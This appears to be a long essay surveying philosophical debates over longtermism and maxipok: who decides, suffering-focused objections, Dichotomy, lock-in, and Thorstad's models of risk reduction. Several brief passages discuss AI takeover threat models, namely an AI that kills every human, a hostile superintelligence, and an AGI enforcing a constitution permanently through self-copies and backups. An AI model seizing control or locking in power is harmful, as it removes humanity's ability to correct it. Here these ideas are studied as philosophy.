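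One of her examples is climate change, which Ord and MacAskill consider less pressing than AI or engineered pathogens because it is less likely to cause extinction. Crary answers that climate change is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and that the harm falls mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups whose vulnerability comes from earlier injustice. She also condemns Beckstead's suggestion that saving lives in rich countries may do more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones. Even if Beckstead is right, a rule that favoured people in rich countries for that reason could give them a stronger claim to help because their country had profited from an injustice.

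Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, reply that they can use historical evidence and support social movements too. If land reform made a country more stable, a longtermist could fund it. Crary thinks this reply misses the point, and she is right that funding reform for stability changes the reason for acting. A government that compensates people only to keep the country stable will stop when it finds a cheaper way to do so.

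Greaves and MacAskill make some room for special ties, allowing that it may always be permissible to save one's own child. They also mention theories that give more weight to our contemporaries than to people in the far future, but doubt that the extra weight would be large enough to change their conclusion. On Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, a tiny cut in existential risk is worth 100 million lives. Someone who gave each living person a thousand times the weight of a future one would still consider that cut as good as saving 100,000 people today.

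But extra weight is a poor way to represent a debt. An employer must pay her workers whether or not their well-being matters more than a stranger's. A better reply for the longtermist is that money a person owes is not hers to give away. Greaves and MacAskill's argument is clearest for people dividing a fixed charitable budget, and a person should pay her debts before she sets that budget. Maxipok could then guide what she does with the rest. Most donors might still have nearly everything they had planned to give, but a state that grew rich through slavery or conquest could have much less.

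### Could the rule justify serious harm?

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the main funders of longtermist projects until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Later that month, the philosopher Émile Torres warned in Salon (2022) that longtermism could "justify" actions much worse than the fraud Bankman-Fried appeared to have committed. Crary likewise thinks that even a tiny improvement in humanity's chances could seem to justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions.

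If only the expected number of lives matters, and 10¹⁶ lives are still to come, then killing a million people would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in ten billion. Bostrom says that "a temporary dip in short-term welfare" might be well worth accepting for a slightly more efficient long-term future.

Cremer and Kemp are more worried about what governments would do with such reasoning. They point to Bostrom's 2019 paper on the possibility that a future invention will destroy civilisation unless governments can prevent anyone from misusing it. He describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers send drones or police to stop dangerous acts. In earlier work he considered pre-emptive strikes on countries that develop such technologies. Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. Cremer and Kemp fear that surveillance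 on this scale could produce the permanent dictatorship that longtermists want to prevent, a danger Bostrom also recognises.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge with side constraints, which are limits on what people may do even to bring about a very good result. They think the French Revolution's contribution to liberal democracy would not justify the guillotine, because prohibitions on such acts are absolute or close to it, and because there is almost always another way to do about as much long-term good. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Bostrom's rule isn't absolute either, since he allows for other moral ends.

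So a longtermist can consistently condemn atrocities. But Bostrom doesn't say when the other ends should take priority, which leaves an official with little guidance in a hard case. Side constraints are also awkward to combine with the reply from high stakes. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls that reply modest because moderate moral views already let people override even the most serious constraints in extreme cases. Someone who believes that 10¹⁶ lives are at stake may think that every decision about extinction is an extreme case, so she needs constraints that are nearly absolute. Even these would rule out only active harms such as killing and torture, and would not stop Arthur from leaving the ten patients to die.

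### Who should decide?

In a paper first posted in 2021, Cremer and Kemp also object to how few people set the priorities. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a handful of very rich donors provide much of their funding. These researchers advise governments, and a report by the UN Secretary-General has taken up their ideas.

Cremer and Kemp think the values behind much of this work are unusual. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally, and total utilitarians are a smaller group still. Transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people outgrow their biological limits, are also a narrow group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of their main association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp accept that unpopular values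 can be correct. But decisions about the pace of technological progress affect people who disagree about it. Someone who hopes to overcome ageing may see slower progress as a danger, while someone who fears new weapons may see it as a protection.

Cremer and Kemp would have citizens' assemblies discuss major proposals before governments adopt them. Voters would have a good reason to reject extreme policies, since they would bear the consequences. Cremer and Kemp also argue that large and varied groups make better decisions. They cite a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a uniform group whose members are individually better at solving them. The model gives some reason to consult more widely about how likely a catastrophe is. It gives less support for letting a majority settle moral questions, because people may disagree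 about what would count as a solution.

Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines. But future generations and animals, unlike people who fear hunger, cannot vote. Still, Bostrom thinks it plausible that most people alive today would support reducing existential risk if they considered it carefully. If he is right, democratic decisions would give existential risk more attention than it gets now, though not necessarily top priority.

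The democratic objection has less force against private donors. Most charities already work on problems other than existential risk, and a foundation that had to win a majority vote for each grant would find it hard to support problems that most people overlook. A donor can pay for a better vaccine without the whole world's permission, but a government that wants to put cameras on everyone, or a company whose experiment could kill people in other countries, has a much weaker claim to decide alone.

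### If survival might do more harm than good

Most of the objections so far accept that a long future would be good, but people with suffering-focused views are less sure. They think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and the strictest give happiness no weight. A civilisation that spreads through space could contain far more suffering than Earth does now.

Suppose H is the amount of happiness that survival would bring in expectation, S is the amount of suffering, and w is how many times more a unit of suffering counts than a unit of happiness. Survival is then good in expectation if

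H > w × S

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a good future with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a 10% chance of a terrible future with 50 units of suffering and no happiness. Expected happiness is 90 and expected suffering is 5.9, so survival has positive expected value for anyone who counts suffering up to about 15 times as much as happiness. For someone who counts it 20 times as much, the expected value is 90 − 118 = −28. If people first cut the chance of the terrible future to 5%, the expected value for her would rise to 95 − 69 = 26. She therefore has reason to work on preventing the worst futures before she tries to make survival more likely.

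Someone who gives suffering extra weight can still agree with maxipok about existential catastrophes other than extinction. A permanent, brutal dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and preventing it is good however much weight suffering has, as long as something better takes its place. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about AI. If a long-lasting civilisation will exist whether or not AI takes control, making that civilisation better is worthwhile even if it would have been better for none to exist.

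Maxipok and a focus on suffering conflict again when a choice affects extinction. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, although he notes that on some theories of value it could be "relatively benign". Suppose a policy would replace a 1% chance of a future full of torment with a 1% chance of painless extinction. Existential risk would stay the same, so maxipok gives no reason to adopt the policy. Someone focused on suffering would think the policy extremely important, especially if there is no limit to how bad a future can be. Bostrom mentions that some fates may be much worse than death but leaves them out of his analysis.

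In another note, he suggests that humanity should ideally gain the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that long deliberation showed this to be best. If people could be trusted to use that option wisely, even a pessimist might want humanity to survive long enough to find out whether it should. But the people deliberating may not be the ones who suffer. A cruel regime is unlikely to abolish itself for the sake of its victims, and farm animals would not take part in the deliberation.

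Animal advocates have reasons to doubt that human survival is automatically good. Human extinction would end factory farming, but it would also leave wild animals to hunger, disease and predators, with nobody to help them. Someone who thinks wild animals suffer more in total than farmed ones may therefore want humanity to survive, provided that later generations will be willing and able to help. Bostrom suggests that if such help matters, a technologically mature civilisation that never provided it could count as a flawed realisation of humanity's potential.

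That makes widening moral concern a possible first priority. If present attitudes last, people might build factory farms on other planets or ignore the suffering of digital minds. Beckstead ranked farm animals lower because he expected that helping them would have little effect on the far future. He would have to reconsider that ranking if campaigns for animals today changed how later civilisations treated every kind of vulnerable mind. Nobody knows how likely that is, but an advocate who expects it can share the longtermist's concern for the far future and still start with animals.

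### Rejecting the values or rejecting the rule

These critics would respond in different ways if asked to assume that survival would bring 10¹⁶ good lives and very little suffering. Most people with suffering-focused views would lose their main reason to doubt that survival is good. Curran would still treat the ten patients, because she already grants that the research does more good in expectation. Cremer and Kemp would still want ordinary people to have a say in which risks to take. Crary would reject the assumption, since she doesn't think anyone can judge how good a future is by adding up well-being from an abstract standpoint.

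Someone can accept the longtermist theory of value without applying maxipok to every decision. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the usual arguments concern a small number of risks and decisions. Showing that the far future should determine nearly every choice requires a further argument. A judge could give all her spare money to biosecurity and still have no reason to consider the far future when deciding whether a landlord must return a tenant's deposit.

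## Whether the future is all or nothing, and whether smaller changes last

Bostrom thought maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or very good. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this condition Dichotomy. The precise version adds that nothing people do can produce a future outside these two clusters. If that is true, trajectory changes can achieve very little. Even if it is false, they matter much less unless they last, and some philosophers doubt that they will.

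### From Dichotomy to maxipok

Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, every bad future is worth between 0 and 1, and every good one is worth between 99 and 100. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds about 1 to the expected value of the future. A trajectory change could add at most 1, and only by making every good future perfect. Anyone who can noticeably reduce the risk is therefore unlikely to find a better option.

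But suppose nobody can cut the risk by more than one in a million, which is worth 0.0001. Work that made every good future better by 0.001 would then be about ten times as valuable, and maxipok would give the wrong answer even though Dichotomy was true. MacAskill and Assadi therefore add two assumptions: that people can make a meaningful difference to the total probability of catastrophe, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. They consider both fairly innocuous and don't dispute them.

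Cotton-Barratt thinks this version of Dichotomy is stricter than what Bostrom had in mind. He finds a weaker version more plausible, in which most things that could become locked in, and that would move civilisation away from the best outcomes, would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Each of those would be an existential catastrophe, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent it. He allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. The weaker version could support maxipok as a rule of thumb, but it can't show that maxipok holds in every important decision.

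### Whether surviving societies converge

Bostrom expects two clusters because many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets others escape. Similarly, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might go on to achieve 90%, as its members worked out what was right and acted on it. Dichotomy would also hold if every surviving society ended up in much the same mediocre condition, because nobody could then make the surviving futures much better or worse.

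A permanent dictator is a counterexample. He might learn what is good and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he could arrange never to hear them. Competition between cultures might push other societies to converge, but people who understood this pressure could agree to resist it.

Wealth offers a better reason to expect convergence. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

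U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral goods. The benefit of spending on herself shrinks as she gets richer, while the benefit of moral spending stays roughly constant. If f(x) is the logarithm of x and g(y) is y divided by a million, she spends her first million on herself and everything after that on moral goods. With a trillion to spend, she would give away 99.9999% of it, although she cares very little about morality. If future people are immensely rich, even weak moral preferences could decide how they use nearly all their resources.

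But some selfish desires don't shrink either. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. A person who only wants to be the richest in the world will stop caring about money once she is, but if many people want this, they will never stop competing. Moral preferences can also be mistaken, and a rich civilisation might spend its wealth on endless temples to its god.

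One reader of the paper replied that people who want to do whatever is actually right, rather than pursue a fixed cause, should come to agree as they share information. Their societies would then be alike, even if they were wrong about morality. Two people with fixed causes, one wanting to help chickens and the other cows, wouldn't come to agree this way, since no fact about the world would settle their dispute. The argument also works only if people start from similar enough views to read the same evidence the same way, which is doubtful in ethics. Convergence may well happen among some groups, but Dichotomy requires it among nearly all the groups that end up with power.

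### A low ceiling on value

A good future might also be easy to reach because value has a low upper limit. In one version of this view, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

where vᵢ(o) is the well-being of person i, counted as zero if that person never exists. The function f always rises with total well-being but never passes a ceiling. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, behaves like this. With a total of 3 units of well-being, tanh gives a value of 0.995, and ten times as much well-being only brings it closer to 1. If most surviving civilisations would reach at least 3 units, they would all be nearly as good as possible.

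MacAskill and Assadi support this with their example of Common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, with almost complete freedom as long as they don't harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and the natural world has recovered. Animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Intuitively, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would be better than the certainty of this one.

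In the debate that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill described a similar society that stays in the solar system for about five billion years. Roughly 10²² stars are within humanity's reach, so if value rises in proportion to size, this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. A 1-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around all those stars, and otherwise extinction, would therefore be better than a guarantee of the solar-system utopia. MacAskill said this seemed to him the worst problem facing classical utilitarianism. But he thought views on which extra people count for less and less were also very problematic, and he had no positive view he was excited about.

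For Dichotomy to hold, the ceiling on value must be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the present world doesn't. In the same debate, Mogensen pointed out that a ceiling could be very high. Expected utility theory, in its most natural extension to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, requires some upper limit on value, but a civilisation could still be only a tiny fraction of the way to that limit. MacAskill answered that people usually believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions, which suggest a low one. He thought a utopia in the solar system would already be more than halfway to the ceiling.

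Another problem is that the value of what people do now would depend on how much good the universe already contains, including the lives of ancient people and distant aliens. Beckstead's asteroid example showed why this is strange. This dependence also undermines the argument for Dichotomy. If the universe holds vast alien populations, humanity can change the universe's total well-being by only a small proportion, and the curve is almost straight over that range. A human civilisation twice as large would then add about twice as much value, as it would without a ceiling.

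Bad futures cause further trouble, because suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. In Common-sense Infernotopia, the whole solar system supports an enormous number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating pain. A decision-maker can let this happen or build a machine. With probability p, the machine brings civilisation to a painless end before the suffering starts. Otherwise, it creates a hell with ten times as many beings. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the machine is better when

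10 × (1 − p) < 1

which means that p must be above 90%. (The paper puts the condition as p below 0.1, apparently because it swaps the two probabilities.) Many people will find 90% about right. If so, terrible futures can differ enormously in value and needn't form a cluster, and making one of them somewhat less terrible could be the best thing anyone can do.

If value has a low upper limit but no lower limit, the result is even more awkward. Suppose one well-run solar system is worth nearly the maximum of 1, while a universe full of misery could be worth −10²². Anyone who gave the miserable universe more than about a 1-in-10²² chance would have to think that survival was bad in expectation. The same reader doubted that so many lives could be worse than death, because people could end their own lives, but he made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. However,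 farm animals cannot choose to end their lives, and digital minds might not be able to either.

### Whether only the best use of resources counts

Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources is vastly better than almost every other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of matter and energy. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible per joule. A civilisation that made valorium would have an extremely good future, and one that made anything else would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

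They take the claim to be that uses of resources, excluding harmful and near-best ones, will produce on average less than a thousandth as much value per unit as the very best uses. Showing that most *possible* uses are worthless is not enough. Almost every way of arranging matter fails to make a working car, but General Motors still makes cars because it is trying to, and future people will also be trying to make things they value.

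Some evidence comes from reports of intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic attacks were worth ten years of life, perhaps all of it. In a survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

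This is weak support for a factor of a thousand. People have no agreed unit for measuring their own ecstasy, and they are recalling events that may have happened years ago. A factor of two between the top two experiences suggests that a few experiences stand far above the rest, but it doesn't show how far the best experience of any possible mind would exceed the ordinary experiences of a future civilisation.

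The Weber-Fechner law suggests the opposite. It holds that a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. Brightness, loudness and weight roughly follow it, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. If pleasure in general worked like this, huge increases in whatever causes it would produce only modest increases in pleasure.

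But the law describes how feelings respond to more of the same thing. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream. The law also doesn't limit what an engineer could achieve by designing a new kind of mind rather than stimulating an existing one more strongly.

People's attitudes to gambles are a little more relevant. Imagine a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so choosing the ten years suggests that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human ones. Most people would probably choose the ten years, but perhaps only because they can't imagine the alternative. There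 was little evolutionary pressure for humans to feel extreme joy, because nothing good that happens in a few minutes increases a person's reproductive success as much as being killed reduces it.

There is even less evidence to judge by under other theories of value. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows whether the deepest possible appreciation would be a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the whole argument, and the evidence gives no good reason to be more confident than they are.

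### Futures divided between groups

Even if only one thing, call it valorium, matters much, the future could still fall between nearly worthless and nearly the best possible, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. If groups that make valorium hold 30% of all resources and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. The same can happen when individuals divide their own wealth between selfish and moral uses.

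People today may be able to influence these shares. If humanity is likely to survive, adding a percentage point to the valorium-makers' 30% does more good than taking a point off existential risk, for the same reason that a point of Flourishing was worth more than a point of Surviving. MacAskill and Assadi consider this one of their two strongest arguments against Dichotomy. The argument is weaker if value has a low ceiling, since a small share of resources might then be enough to reach that ceiling, as long as nobody uses the rest to cause suffering.

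The reader who defended convergence objects that this works only if there are few groups. If thousands of groups settled different regions, good and bad results would average out, so most surviving futures would have nearly the same total value.

He is right up to a point. Suppose each group independently has a 30% chance of making valorium and all the groups hold equal shares. With four groups, the total share devoted to valorium could easily be 0%, 25% or 50%. With 10,000 groups, it would almost always be between 29% and 31%. But averaging removes only the differences due to luck. All the groups would come from the same civilisation and inherit some of its laws, education and technology. If changes made before they separated raised each group's chance from 30% to 40%, the total would rise to about 40% even with 10,000 groups. So the objection succeeds only if nothing done before the separation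 can affect all the groups.

### Averaging over different views

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how good valorium would be. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty itself counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone thinks two views about the future are equally likely. On one, the future will be worth either 0 or 100. On the other, five values are equally likely. Her overall probability for each value is the average of the probabilities it has on the two views.

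| Value of the future | If Dichotomy is true | If value varies continuously | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 25 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 75 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 20% | 35% |

She should assign a 30% probability to a future between the two extremes, so the average of the two views isn't all or nothing, even though one of them is.

This stops working if much more is at stake on the dichotomous view. Suppose its good futures are worth 10,000 on the same scale, while the other view's best is still worth 100. The future then has a 25% chance of being worth 10,000 and a 75% chance of being worth 100 or less. Even 100 is nearly worthless compared with 10,000, so Dichotomy is true again.

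Whether the stakes differ depends on how one compares value across moral theories, and philosophers have not agreed on a method. One option is to assume that the difference in value between the best possible future and an empty one is the same on every theory. Each theory's best future then counts equally, and the averaging argument succeeds. Another option is to assume that something ordinary, such as stubbing a toe, is equally bad on every theory. The best futures would then be far more valuable on a theory where valorium is a thousand times better than most things than on other theories, and the averaging argument could fail.

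MacAskill and Assadi reply that this second kind of comparison leads to absurd results. Someone might be 10% confident that valorium is 1,000 times better than other uses, and 1% confident that it is 100,000 times better. Multiplying each factor by its probability gives 100 and 1,000, so the less likely view matters more. A still less likely view with a factor of ten billion would matter even more, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding such views. This resembles the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles every time a coin lands heads, and the expected prize is infinite.

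This is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but defenders of existential-risk work should be careful about using it, because Bostrom's calculations also multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values. Even without the comparison, if the stakes are similar on both views, someone who is 90% confident in Dichotomy should reduce her estimate of the value of trajectory changes by about 90% rather than to zero.

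### Whether smaller changes wash out

In the debate Tremlett hosted, Mogensen raised the worry that Maxipok might still be nearly right if only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Extinction is permanent, but later generations can change the values and institutions they inherit, so even a world war or a global dictatorship might make no difference to the average value of the future after a million years.

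Preventing extinction also has very lasting benefits only if humanity then survives for a long time. Mogensen therefore thinks the case for longtermism depends heavily on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

A reform's value depends heavily on how long it lasts, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose humanity is sure to last a billion years if it avoids a particular extinction risk, and a reform makes civilisation 5% better but has a 1% chance of collapsing each century. The reform lasts 10,000 years on average, or one hundred-thousandth of that future, so it is worth as much as cutting the extinction risk by one in two million. If the reform instead has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, it is worth as much as cutting that risk by half a percentage point, which is 10,000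 times more.

MacAskill and Assadi point out, however, that anyone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects should follow a narrower rule than maxipok. This rule, which they call Max-PS, is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. A permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, but on this view no dictatorship would be permanent. Although Ord ranks AI first among existential risks, work to keep it under control would also matter much less, because even an AI that killed every human could carry on a civilisation that humans had started.

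MacAskill and Assadi reject the view because they think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. For one way it could happen, they cite Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) told to enforce a constitution could do so indefinitely. Human officials die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but an AGI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and reload the original to check whether later versions had changed. A government with this technology could make its system very hard to overthrow from within.

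Space settlement could also make early decisions permanent. If a group can defend a star system against a much richer attacker, the first settlers may keep whatever they claim. Attackers would have to hit targets light-years away. Defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy the resources the attackers wanted.

A change doesn't have to last until then on its own. A dictator who takes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, during which his government might develop AGI. MacAskill compared this to billiards, where one ball matters because of the next one it hits. Laws about digital minds or property in space could have permanent effects in this way even if nobody meant the laws to be permanent.

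The reader mentioned earlier doubts that an AGI would preserve a set of values so reliably. It would keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change how it pursued its goals and what its concepts meant. For example, it might have to apply a constitution that protects "persons" to minds its authors never imagined. Reloading the original system would correct copying errors, but the original would have to interpret the same new cases. He also argues that rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, which would give a locked-in regime occasional chances to break down.

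These are serious objections to the idea that values could stay fixed for billions of years. They are weaker objections to the idea of a permanent distribution of power, since the rulers of a star system could change their minds many times without losing control of it. It would then be easier to influence who controls the future than what they do with it, which would make the value of influencing who has control harder to predict.

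How likely lock-in is remains a matter of judgement, and MacAskill and Mogensen had no data that could settle the question when they discussed it. MacAskill told Mogensen he thought lock-in "quite a bit more likely" this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

### The 2025 debate on the EA Forum

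*Existential Choices Debate Week* ran from 17 to 23 March 2025 on the EA Forum, the main online forum for effective altruists. Users rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, "on the margin", reducing the chance of our extinction is better than increasing the value of futures where we survive. "On the margin" meant the best use of the next person or funder with no preference between the two. The guests in the written debate were MacAskill, Mogensen, Tyler John, the independent researcher Michael St Jules, and Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development.

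Among commenters in the discussion thread whose votes were shown, 54 leaned towards disagreeing with the statement, 29 leaned towards agreeing, and one was neutral. These counts leave out people who voted without commenting, so they may not reflect the overall vote. But they show that there was no consensus for putting extinction first, even among people who take these risks unusually seriously.

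The reasons people gave, which Tremlett (2025) collected in *Discussion Thread*, are more informative. Tremlett himself preferred to work on extinction because many moral views recommend it, and because visions of the future that he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. A user called Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that many people already have reason to prevent extinction, while few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future.

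St Jules agreed with many longtermists who favour trajectory changes, but started from an almost opposite view. He leans towards a person-affecting view, so for him preventing extinction mainly helps the billions of people who would otherwise die in it. If humanity survives, however, the number of beings whose lives could go well or badly might be astronomical, and he would put them first. MacAskill raised the problem Bostrom had noted, that actions now change who will exist. St Jules replied that on some person-affecting views it is still better for a happier person to exist than a less happy one, even though it is no better for either to exist than for neither to exist.

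The vote is hard to interpret because "our" extinction in the statement meant the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI systems that outlived humanity. Cotton-Barratt therefore counted most work on existential risk from AI as improving surviving futures, and he disagreed strongly with the statement even though he thought that work deserved the most attention. William Kiely ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly. The two might fund many of the same projects. A user called jackva objected to the exercise partly because few projects fall predictably on one side of the question.

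### Evidence that could change people's minds

Some voters said what would persuade them. In Tremlett's thread, Nick Laing wrote that work aimed at the far future probably loses almost all its value within 20 years, but that he would reconsider if someone showed him projects from 20 years ago that were specifically aimed at the future and still mattered. That is a fair test of whether people can deliberately do work that lasts, although lasting 20 years is very weak evidence of lasting a million. Long-lived constitutions and religions are better evidence that early choices can persist, but many of their effects were unplanned.

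AI systems may offer a more direct test of lock-in. Researchers could give a system a constitution, let it learn and replace itself many times, and see whether later versions still applied the rules to unfamiliar cases as the first one had. If they did, people who expect smaller changes to fade should become less confident. If later versions steadily drifted from the rules despite backups and checks, that would weaken the case for trying to shape permanent institutions now.

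Someone who rejects Dichotomy should take it more seriously if groups with very different values kept reaching the same moral conclusions after long, well-informed discussion, and then gave up wealth or power to act on them. Agreement without sacrifice would be weaker evidence, since people don't always do what they agree is right. If the groups stayed divided, or agreed only when one of them controlled the discussion, a follower of maxipok would have more reason to care how power is shared among the survivors.

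Evidence about pleasure could help too, especially if it let us compare experiences without relying on people's own ratings. But no experiment can show whether a galaxy of happy people is worth much more than a solar system of them. MacAskill and Mogensen could agree on every fact about the two populations and still disagree about how much more the larger one is worth.

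## How much a small reduction in risk is worth

The prospect of a galaxy full of happy people can justify spending money today only if preventing a catastrophe now would give humanity a reasonable chance of reaching that future. Bostrom assumed that it would when he estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts that the value of good lives adds up and that people should maximise expected value, but he argues that small reductions in risk may be worth far less than longtermists think.

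### One safer century

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if existential risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

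Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk has cancelled out, as the table shows for a cut of 10%.

| Risk per century | Rise in the chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Gain |
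|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.2% | 0.02 percentage points | 500 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

When the risk is high, a 10% cut is more likely to save humanity, but another catastrophe will probably follow soon. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century. Each percentage point of reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, so one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

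A tenth of a century for eight billion people is still 80 billion years of life, so the model gives no reason to neglect a project that could cut the risk by 10%. But it does undermine claims about the value of tiny reductions. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth less than one year of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

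He also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable. If the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one, the 10% cut is worth half a century at a risk of 20%. If it is worth N² times as much, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. With cubic growth, which might happen if settlers spread through space in all directions, the cut is worth about 60 centuries. Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. At a starting risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

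### If the danger soon passes

The result changes if humanity is living through a time of perils, with a high risk now and a very low one for those who survive it. Suppose the danger lasts for N centuries, including this one, and the risk is s per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is at most fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future.

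If r is 20%, f is 10%, and the risk drops to 0.1% after this century, the two terms are 0.02 and 19.98 centuries. The gain is 20 centuries, or 200 times what it would be without the drop. The next table gives the gain, in centuries, for other cases with the same r and f.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
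| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, she should spend a lot on staying alive, because she could have a long life afterwards. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and should spend the money on enjoying the time she has.

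His conclusion that high risk weakens the case for reducing it therefore doesn't always hold. If the danger ends with this century, cutting the risk by 10% is worth more when the risk is higher, because it adds more to humanity's chance of reaching safety.

Even 20 centuries is far less than Bostrom had in mind. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk in each later century would have to be about one in ten million. The same 10% cut would then be worth about 200,000 centuries.

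### Reasons to expect a drop

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise. Ord hopes humanity's wisdom will catch up as it develops virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither virtue seems able to reduce the risk enough. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to care equally about everyone alive, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as before. More patient governments would help too, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

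Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his economic model, the risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. If societies spend their money in the best way, the risk can rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a drop in risk, but he doubts two of its assumptions. The risks that worry longtermists most come from new technology rather than consumption, and safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. Societies also spend too little on protection that benefits everyone, as Bostrom himself argued.

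Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six from all causes. A colony on Mars would help much less against a hostile superintelligence, or against people determined to spread a pathogen there. Colonies many light-years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but humanity would have to survive for thousands of years to build them.

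Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger. This is a large omission, because many people who think the risk is high think so because of AI. Humanity builds the first superintelligent system only once, so if that goes well, the same danger need not return every century. Such systems might also detect and stop other threats. If an AGI could enforce a constitution for billions of years, it could perhaps enforce a ban on engineered pathogens for as long. But this might require the kind of permanent power that made Strong World Government a bad trade-off.

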